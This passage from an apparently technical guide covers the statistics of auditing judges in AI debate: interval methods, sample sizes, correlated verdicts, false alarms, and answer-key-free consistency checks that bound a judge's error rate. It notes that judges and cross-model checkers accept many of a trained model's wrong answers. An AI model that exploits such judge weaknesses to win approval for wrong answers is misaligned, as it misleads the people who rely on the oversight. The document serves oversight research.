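Simple confidence intervals for MCC can be unreliable in small samples. In *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) simulated samples of 50 cases in which a tenth were positive and the true MCC was 0.8. The simplest 95% interval contained the true value only 86% of the time. Fisher's z transformation, which allows for lopsided errors near the ends of the scale, raised this to 94%. With 1,000 debates, the transformation gives intervals of about 0.56 to 0.66 for the early judge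 and 0.31 to 0.39 for the late one.

Smaller changes take larger samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reward gap from 0.60 to 0.50, an auditor needs about 1,400 debates at each checkpoint if the two checkpoints use different questions. Fewer debates are needed if they use the same questions, because some questions are hard at both checkpoints. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where using the same questions reduces the variance by a third, which would bring the number down to a little over 900.

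Several things can make a sample less informative than it looks:

- Wrong answers become scarce as the proposer improves. If 95% of answers are correct, 1,000 debates include only 50 wrong ones, and an acceptance rate of 30% for those has a margin of about 13 points either way. Adding harder questions helps.
- Repeated debates on one question tend to go the same way. With eight debates on each of 125 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same question, 1,000 debates are worth about 320 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct margin was three times the naive one.
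- Frequent checks cause false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this. A simpler rule is to stop only after two bad checkpoints in a row.

The same caution applies to coded transcripts. If coders find no goalpost shifts in 100 debates, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

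### When nobody knows the answers

Debate is most useful on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human judgement with the truth in fields such as mathematics, and looking for known biases elsewhere. They accept that good results in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, and that judges may have biases nobody has thought to look for. They also leave open how much systematic error is too much.

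One check gives a lower bound on the judge's error rate without an answer key. It uses questions where exactly one of two answers must be right, and runs a separate debate for each answer, with the proposer defending it. If the judge accepts both answers or rejects both, one of its two verdicts is wrong. If the late judge from the worked audit still accepts 40% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and decides the two debates independently, it will be inconsistent on 59% of the pairs, so at least 29.5% of its verdicts must be wrong. The true figure is 32.5%. The bound is close here because most of the judge's mistakes are rejections. The check would not detect a judge that consistently accepted the wrong answer and rejected the right one.

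An auditor can also plant errors in work that experts have already checked and count how many the judge accepts. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a trained proposer's own mistakes, so a low count is less informative than a high one.

Asking other models to judge the same answers is a weak substitute for knowing which answers are correct. When Zhou asked three models from different families, all three accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Making a judge write down its own answer before assessing the proposer's reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%, but that judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a test on programming problems, the same rule made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

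For harder questions, developers can pay experts to investigate a small random sample of answers at length. If the experts are reliable and find 70 answers correct and 30 wrong, a reward gap of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.18. That is precise enough to show that the judge still favours correct answers, but not to detect a fall to 0.50.
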